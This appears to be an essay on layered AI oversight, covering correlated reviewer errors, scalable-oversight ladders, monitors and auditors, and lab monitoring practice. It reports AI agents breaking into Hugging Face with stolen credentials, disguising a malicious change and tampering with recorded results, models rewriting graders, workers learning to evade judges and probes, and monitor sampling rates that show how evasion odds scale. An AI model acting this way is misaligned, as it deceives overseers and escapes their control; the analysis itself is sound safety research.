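$$\alpha\, z_1\, p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha)\, z_2\, p_2(1-p_2)$$

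In the code example, about 86 sound changes and 32 faulty ones get a mixed review. Series approval is better only if a faulty change does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That condition seems easy to meet for a shop whose product page may crash. It is even easier to meet because the worker can revise a rejected change and try again, whereas the model treats a rejected project as lost.

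So far the reviewers' error rates have been fixed. Sah and Stiglitz then let each reviewer set its own bar for approval, based on an estimate of the project's value that contains some random error. The best bar is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, the lower reviewer knows that whatever it passes will be rechecked, and the upper one knows that everything it receives has already passed a check. In a polyarchy, an approval is final and some of the projects have already been rejected by another firm.

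When reviewers' error rates are fixed, a smaller share of good projects favours the hierarchy. Letting reviewers set their own approval thresholds can reverse this. In one such case that Sah and Stiglitz solve fully, where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half of the projects are good.

In this model, a reviewer with a competent reviewer above it is right to be lenient. I expect training to produce the same policy if both layers' rewards depend on the final result. The policy stays right only while the upper layer performs as it did in training. If the company later gives the upper layer less time or replaces it with a cheaper model, the lower layer will be too lenient, even though its own work hasn't changed. Rewarding each layer for its own verdicts avoids this, provided the trainer has labels for them.

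More review also costs more. In a later article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh that cost against the gain from extra evaluations and work out how large each kind of organisation should be.

### Layers that see only summaries

In the code example, the upper layer reads the same changes as the lower one, and their miss rates multiply. With 30,000 changes a day, an upper layer may read only reports, and the information lost in each summary then compounds. If each summary keeps 95% of what the next layer needs to know, three layers of summaries keep 86%, and ten keep 60%. An overseer that would catch 80% of faults from the full record catches at most about 69% if the summaries omit 14% of the faults.

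*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) used losses of this kind to explain why firms don't grow forever. One manager can keep track of only so much, so a bigger firm needs more layers, and people at the top know less and less about what happens at the bottom. Economists call this loss of control, and it occurs even if the firm's business never changes.

A flat 95% may be too optimistic for overseers, because summaries don't omit information at random. A reviewer can't mention a fault it overlooked. In the shop with the deleted filter, a report on the original approval might have read "missing products already handled". That would have been true, but it would have given the next layer no reason to ask what happens if someone removes the filter. In the worst case, the summaries omit exactly the faults that the lower layer missed, and the upper layer, however skilled,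 catches none of them.

Calvo and Wellisz qualified the argument about firm size by showing that, in their model, loss of control limits the height of a hierarchy only if employees know when a supervisor is watching. If they can't tell, they have to behave as if they might be watched at any time, and the firm can add layers freely. This is a reason for the upper layer to open the full record of a random sample of cases without letting the lower layer know which ones it will check. But the model is about effort, and surprise inspections don't help a reviewer that is already trying hard but has a blind spot.

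### How similar are different models' mistakes?

The bad share after two layers was anywhere from 0.5% to 2.3%, depending on how similar the mistakes were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of that similarity. The difficulty is that two accurate models agree most of the time just by both being right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance:

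$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were independent and had the same accuracy. The full version also uses each model's confidence in each answer. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, if two independent reviewers each miss 20% of faults, they both catch 64% of faulty changes and both miss 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 and both miss 12%. If $\kappa$ is also 0.5 on sound changes, two layers leave a bad share of 1.4%, roughly midway between the extremes.

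Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

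Similarity also reduces what a model can learn from its overseer. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on a weaker model's labels, the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training.

Choosing review models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that mistakes grew more alike as ability rose, even between developers.

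*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested newer models and found the same pattern, but stronger. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it counted weaker models equally. But if 15 models of that quality had made their mistakes independently, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

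These tests mostly measure how well models answer questions, and a reviewer that can't solve a problem may still spot a flaw in someone else's solution. In the study by Buvanesh and colleagues, a different model ranked code solutions much better than the model that had written them. I think the evidence suggests that adding a second model is useful, but reduces errors far less than we would calculate by assuming the two reviewers' errors are independent. A developer can measure the difference by planting faults and counting how many get past both reviewers.

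Layers can also become more alike by reading each other's output. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, teams of large models reach near-total agreement and correct almost no errors, while small models keep more of their independence. The paper's explanation is that capable models write persuasive reasons, so later models defer to them. If so, an upper layer should commit to its own verdict before it sees the lower layer's.

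### Checking the work of a whole team

Layers also matter when an orchestrator combines the work of several agents, since it can check each part or only join the parts together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks ranging from financial analysis to software repair.

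Their best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central orchestrator. It is easy to misread. A single agent failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. The two figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, from the record of each run. The success rates give a much calmer picture:

| | One agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
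|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Failure rate compared with one agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Average turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |

The orchestrator made up for the damage caused by splitting up the work, but on average the team only matched a single agent and took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. Central coordination improved performance by 81% in financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions, but halved it in a planning game where each step depends on the last.

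Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in systems that checked the agents' outputs and rose by 4.6% in systems that didn't. That fits the idea that checking stops errors from spreading, but the researchers' measure of error spread no longer predicted success by itself once they accounted for other differences between the systems, such as efficiency. They also found that in centrally run teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one.

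A more recent theoretical paper, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), shows that if $n$ agents each do one part, their errors are independent, and any uncaught error makes the result wrong, the team fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent does on one part. In the earlier example, five workers that each failed 10% of the time made the answer wrong 41% of the time. An orchestrator that catches 80% of the errors would bring this down to 9.6%, about the same as one worker's rate on one part. The calculation assumes the orchestrator catches the same share of errors in every part, and it doesn't hold if the orchestrator shares its workers' blind spots.

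### Weak overseers for strong systems

So far, each layer has reviewed work that it could in principle understand. People also propose using layers for a harder job, supervising systems more capable than any trusted overseer. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and tried to quantify it.

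When two layers review the same change, a fault gets through only if both miss it, so two independent reviewers that each catch 80% of faults together catch 96%. A ladder, by contrast, works only if every step works, so two independent steps that each work 80% of the time give a ladder that works only 64% of the time. People add steps anyway because this makes each one shorter.

Engels and colleagues measured the steps with games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They played many models against each other in both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two ratings predicts who wins:

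$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's general Elo rating, which comes from people's votes on a public chatbot leaderboard, to see how much a generally smarter model gains as an overseer and as an opponent. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed, with the best number of steps, when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

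| Game | As models get generally stronger | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden opponent in a group discussion | Overseers gain more than opponents | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | Judges gain, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Reviewing code for hidden harmful behaviour | Opponents gain more than overseers | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a role-played scenario | Overseers gain, opponents barely do | 9.4% |

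The debate figure looks like the encouraging one, but a judge that tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The best number of steps depends on whether the overseer or its opponent has the advantage when the two are equally capable. Suppose ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and the target is 800 points above the first overseer. If the overseer's role is worth an extra 400 points, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 31% with six. If neither role has an advantage, one step succeeds only 1% of the time, and dividing the gap into more steps lowers the success rate further.

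In three of the four games, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In the fourth, code review, opponents gain more from general ability than reviewers do. Two steps were best there for a limited range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. Stronger opponents produced working code more often, but they didn't hide the harmful behaviour any better.

The percentages should not be taken literally. The researchers prompted ordinary models to act as overseers and opponents rather than training them for those roles, so the figures may not apply to trained overseers. The calculation also multiplies the steps' probabilities as if they were independent, which the researchers list as a limitation. If one bad step produces a subtly untrustworthy overseer, every step above it is at risk. I find the condition for success more useful than the percentages. A ladder helps where overseeing is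 easier than evading at equal ability, so a developer should measure that before building one.

### When workers learn from an inaccurate overseer

An overseer's mistakes also affect the workers below it, because developers train workers on overseers' verdicts. In the code example, 36% of the bottom layer's rejections were false alarms. As with early forecasts, mistakes that the worker can't predict would only add noise to its training.

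Whether the model being trained can predict a monitor's errors matters more than how many errors the monitor makes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the full reward without solving anything. A monitor penalised attempts that it judged to be cheating. Some monitors were artificial, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels so that the monitor was right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Others were realistic, either a large language model acting as judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity.

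The artificial monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate did at least as well as realistic ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Most runs against the realistic monitors still ended in cheating. The artificial monitors' errors were random, so the workers had no pattern to learn, whereas the judge and the probe had consistent weaknesses that the workers found.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the result for the artificial monitors. A solved problem earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the monitor's penalty was 3. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. Wong and colleagues give the average rewards for the 90% monitor, and those for the other rows can be calculated the same way.

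| Monitor's accuracy | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Cheating no longer earns the worker more reward than honest work once the monitor is right about 83% of the time. This threshold also depends on how often the worker's honest attempts succeed. If they succeed only 20% of the time, the monitor has to be 90% accurate, and if they succeed 49% of the time, 76% is enough. This may partly explain why workers cheated less on easier problems. With no monitor, every run on the hardest set of problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest.

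Among the workers trained against realistic monitors, those trained against the judge learned to make their cheating look legitimate. Those trained against the probe first used kinds of cheating that it already missed, and later changed their own internal activity so that it detected less. When the researchers discarded the attempts that the probe flagged, instead of penalising them, the internal changes didn't appear, but some workers still cheated in the ways the probe had missed from the start.

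A test given before training didn't predict which judges would stay accurate during it. Four judges scored about equally well on the test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training and left the worker better at the real task. The experiments used one small worker, and a larger one might find subtler weaknesses in the judges.

The most worrying result for layered review is that a worker trained against one judge also became better at getting past judges that took no part in the training. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalties fell by 43%. Three other judges, from different companies, reviewed the same work, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

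That undermines the arithmetic this section began with. Suppose that training against the bottom layer raises its miss rate from 20% to 60%, and that three-quarters of the increase carries over to the second layer, which then misses 50%. Even if the layers' remaining mistakes are independent, 60 of the 100 faulty changes get past the bottom layer and 30 get past both. Then 3.6% of the approved work is bad, up from 2.3% with one layer before the training.

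## What overseers in use have shown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by three outsiders, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work on site with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions.

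Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million, three people reading 250 words a minute for ten hours a day would have finished about one transcript in the six days. So the researchers left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. These agents were overseers with no known correct answers to check against, and the people relying on them recorded what went wrong.

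### More analysis than people could check

The analysts often managed large trees of sub-agents. In each main search, GPT-5.6 Sol checked every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analyst then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read the write-ups and inspected a few extracts themselves.

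The researchers had enough computation but too little time to read what the analysts produced. They used about $400,000 of free credits, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, and for at least two of them they had no time to read much of the resulting analysis. Spot checks were also slow, because a short extract made little sense without the surrounding context.

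Some errors therefore went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had tampered with the recorded results of their own commands. The researchers discovered the tampering on their third visit, more than two weeks after they started. A new search found at least 96 such transcripts but missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways.

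The evidence for all of these errors was available as soon as the analyst made them. The delay came from how slowly people can read, and it would have been longer if the analyst had produced more work. In the shop with the deleted filter, by contrast, the trainer had to wait for something to happen.

The analysts did better on questions with checkable answers. The researchers picked 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and asked an analyst to find who wrote each one. With the final set of transcripts, it found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. An earlier round of this test showed that the transcripts OpenAI first supplied covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, estimated that those transcripts covered roughly 30%, and supplied a much fuller set.

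Analysts also helped to estimate when each action took place, using moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the estimates, the researchers hid known times and predicted them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. But as with bail decisions, the cases with known answers were not a random sample. The known times were bunched together, so the tests mostly covered periods that were easy to estimate. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those actions were accurate to within a few minutes.

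They had no comparable test for whether a summary was fair.

### Analysts that adopted the agent's viewpoint

When GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed agents' transcripts, it often uncritically adopted the agent's perspective. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues considered it substantially misleading.

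A second analyst, asked to review the same behaviour, said the first might have made it sound too concerning, since the agent had approval from the other agents and, as far as it knew, might have had the project owner's approval too.

The second reviewer had the same blind spot as the first. It would have made the result worse rather than just adding nothing, because it gave a plausible reason for softening an account that was already too mild. Anyone who treated its opinion as independent would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

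Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that human reviewers of code face a similar risk. Because an AI agent's code arrives with the agent's explanation, reviewers tend to confirm the stated intent instead of evaluating the code independently. They argue that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. They predict this from how the review process works and did not observe reviewers. If they are right, an overseer should read the code or the list of actions before the explanation.

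The analysts' habit of retelling the agent's own story could come from their training, from reading millions of tokens of one agent's reasoning, or from their instructions. Training could produce the habit if raters reward analyses that sound coherent, because the agent's own story usually is coherent. The instructions probably had some effect, since different prompts gave the researchers somewhat better results. Testing whether the training signal was responsible would require training two analysts that differ only in what earned them reward, then giving both the same transcripts.

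The investigation doesn't provide an error rate either. Nobody checked a random sample of the thousand pages, and the known errors are those somebody happened to catch. Wijk and colleagues expect there are more.

The researchers also could not rule out that an analyst had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the analysts, was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

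They judge that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful and better calibrated reports. Nobody tested this. At 3 million tokens per transcript, one person would need about 94 working years to read everything once. They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The realistic alternative was to have people read a tiny sample carefully, which would have given a more reliable picture of a few agents but missed most of what the agents did together.

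### Auditing transcripts that people have labelled

Measuring an AI auditor's error rate requires transcripts for which the correct verdicts are already known. In October 2025, METR's human reviewers labelled some of its transcripts of AI models working on test tasks for misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests of AI auditors with the two original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

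The strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's true ability), with false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts. Some of the cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers on that case. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. Like planted bugs, these cases may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

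Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A refusal is neither a false approval nor a false alarm, but it becomes a false approval if a company treats it as "nothing found".

An auditor with a 5% false alarm rate can create a lot of work for people when it reads many transcripts. Suppose a company audits 100,000 transcripts, 1% of them bad, with an auditor that catches 80% of the bad ones. It flags 800 bad transcripts and 4,950 innocent ones, so only 14% of the flags are correct. If a person needs half an hour to check each flag, checking them all takes 2,875 hours, and 200 bad transcripts still get through. The company could make the auditor more sensitive to catch some of those, but Hall and Thompson found that this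 also gives people more false alarms to sort through. They conclude that the models they tested are not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

They are much more positive about using auditors to estimate how common a problem is. That doesn't require knowing which flags are correct. If $q$ is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, $d$ the share of bad ones it catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, the standard correction is

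$$\text{share that is bad} = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, and (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the correct answer of 1%.

The estimate depends on knowing $f$, however. An auditor that raised false alarms on 5% of METR's test tasks might do so on 5.5% of a company's ordinary work. If the company still assumed 5%, this would happen:

| True share of bad transcripts | Estimate if the false alarm rate is 5%, as assumed | Estimate if it is really 5.5% |
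|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.5% |

So the method is good for common faults but poor for rare ones unless people regularly label a random sample of the company's own transcripts to keep $f$ up to date. It is also of limited use for training. A trainer could use it to check whether a new version of a worker cheats more often than the old one, but using the individual flags as labels would mislabel about 86% of the flagged transcripts.

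### Monitors that report after the work is done

AI companies also continuously monitor their own coding agents. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving roughly 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. At Anthropic, several automated stages narrow the traffic to about thirty summaries a week for people to read. Both companies' monitors work offline, reviewing sessions after they finish.

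Anthropic has since published more detail in its August 2026 risk report. Two monitors cover different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates, as ai.rud.is (2026), a blog, summarises them:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent set-ups | The model's output only | All |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | The model's output only | 5% |
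| High-impact actions by common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling catches repeated misbehaviour much better than a single bad act. If the 25% rate applies to each action independently, an agent that takes one harmful high-impact action escapes the second monitor 75% of the time, but one that takes ten escapes it about 6% of the time. At a 0.2% rate, all ten harmful actions would escape 98% of the time. The first monitor may still detect something in the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't see what the agent was asked to do.

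A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. That would produce about 2,600 expert verdicts a year, a useful training set, but all on work that a monitor had already flagged. A monitor trained on these verdicts could learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it would learn nothing about the faults it misses.

The delay matters most when the agent is changing shared code. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitor's risk score may arrive after a person has reviewed or merged the change. In that case, the person decides mostly from the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, and fixed rules. Anthropic merges 30,000 changes a day, so a 30-minute delay would let about 625 changes through before the first verdict arrived. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed pull request monitoring as a separate measure, and that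 monitoring may close part of this gap.

A late verdict can still be useful, because the company can still undo the change. A verdict after half an hour also provides a training signal much sooner than a crash after five months. But the verdict is another AI's opinion, and that AI may share the worker's blind spots. The verdict also helps only if somebody acts on it. Carlucci and colleagues describe failures such as a warning that sits in a queue and a correct decision to shut down an agent that takes too long to get through the company's own procedures.

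Researchers applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to an imaginary AI company based on public documents. They were looking for dangers that arise even when every part works as intended, and three of these affect how overseers learn.

Monitoring can weaken gradually because people get annoyed by rules that never catch a real problem and remove them. Doing so treats a lack of recorded faults as evidence that there are no faults, but a rule against something rare and catastrophic would almost never catch anything even if it worked perfectly.

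A monitor can also weaken overnight when a company replaces the model behind its coding agents, because the monitor's settings still fit the old model. The same mismatch hurt critics when their workers changed, but here it arises as soon as the model is upgraded, before anyone has collected new examples.

The slowest change is in the code. Agents write code, tests and documentation, which become the standard for judging the next agent's work. If the agents consistently overlook missing products, their tests won't check for them, and after some months a reviewer trained to predict test results will have learned to overlook them too.

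Carlucci and colleagues stress that they have not confirmed that any of this happens. Confirming it would take internal records, such as the time between an alert and someone acting on it. They recommend that companies publish summary figures from these records and give an auditor the full data.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and added a classifier to monitor them, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Wong and colleagues' results from training workers against a monitor justify this concern. The simplest way to remove the incentive is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward, but then the monitor can only warn people. Anthropic has resumed most of this training, though some high-risk environments remain paused until people can review them.

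### Feedback that depends on what others do

Monitors get an occasional expert verdict, but some overseers in use get their feedback mostly from the behaviour of whoever they advise. OpenAI judges its code reviewer partly by whether programmers act on its comments. This signal is free and arrives within hours, and a programmer who rewrites the code has usually decided that the comment was right.

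But how often developers act on review comments depends on how persuasive and convenient the comments are, as well as whether they are correct. Developers readily act on a comment about a misleading variable name, but may put off one that requires redesigning a module. Bugs that the reviewer never mentioned don't affect the score, because it only counts comments that were made.

The signal also gets weaker as AI takes over the writing. If human authors act on 80% of correct comments and 20% of false alarms, they will act on 62% of the comments from a reviewer that is right 70% of the time, and 50% from one that is right half the time. By the formula used earlier to compare overseers, telling the two reviewers apart takes about 265 comments from each. If the authors are instead AI agents that act on 90% of correct comments and 80% of false alarms, the two rates become 87% and 85%, and telling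 the reviewers apart takes about 4,700 comments from each. A trainer who rewarded a reviewer for comments that such agents accept would barely be rewarding correctness.

Real incidents are a better test, and Anthropic has used them. Its automated review could have prevented about a third of the bugs behind past Claude.ai incidents from reaching users, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. These bugs were probably harder to find than average, because they had all got past the checks in place at the time. But the test included only faulty changes, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The estimate also assumes that each change's author would have acted on the warning.

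Feedback was even more indirect in Anthropic's Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI ran a small shop and was later given an AI manager. The shop's profit measures the manager's work only indirectly, because the manager doesn't sell anything. It can approve or refuse a discount, but nobody knows whether a customer who got the discount would have paid full price, or whether one who was refused and left would have bought with it. Profit also depends on whether the shopkeeper follows instructions and on what customers want that week.

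A trainer can learn little from a single shop. If profit rises after the manager arrives, the cause could be the manager, a better shopkeeper model or a popular new product. Separating these causes would require many shops, some with a manager and some without, or a simulation good enough to replay the same week with and without the manager. A single case can reveal an unforeseen way for a manager to fail, but not how often managers fail that way or whether a different reward would have prevented it.

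### A thousand agents and an exact check

At the opposite extreme, a program can check every piece of work exactly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lead agent and 999 helpers at Anthropic reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and let the lead agent decide how to organise the work. A result counted only once Lean, a proof-checking program, accepted it.

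The lead agent first assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each statement. After about 27 minutes they had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 statements that the helpers estimated would take too long, and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes. The team then returned to the harder statements. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to the hardest, which they split into 2,418 subtasks in a tree up to ten levels deep. The whole proof took 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for Anthropic's previous version, though the team started with 47 results from that earlier work.

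Lean would reject a faulty proof, so an error at the lowest level of delegation could not be passed up as a false claim, and the lead agent didn't have to trust its helpers or read their work. Without such a check, ten levels of delegation would usually be a serious problem, because each layer of reporting loses information.

Even a perfect proof checker didn't grade the lead agent's decisions. Lean could confirm that the ten statements were proved, but not that setting the other 47 aside was the best use of the time. To test that, Anthropic would have had to rerun the project from the 27th minute with a different plan, again using most of a thousand agents.

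One forecast did get tested. An agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest statement at under 1%, and the team finished it. One success can't prove that the estimate was unreasonable at the time. But if the lead agent had accepted the estimate and given up, nobody would have had reason to question it.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. When Anthropic had teams of agents search for security holes, the agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each hole was real and new. The coordinated team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 holes. If the arbiter approves a hole that isn't real, the count rises and the team looks better. Before training the team or the arbiter on such results, somebody would have to try to reproduce a random sample of the holes, including some that the arbiter rejected.
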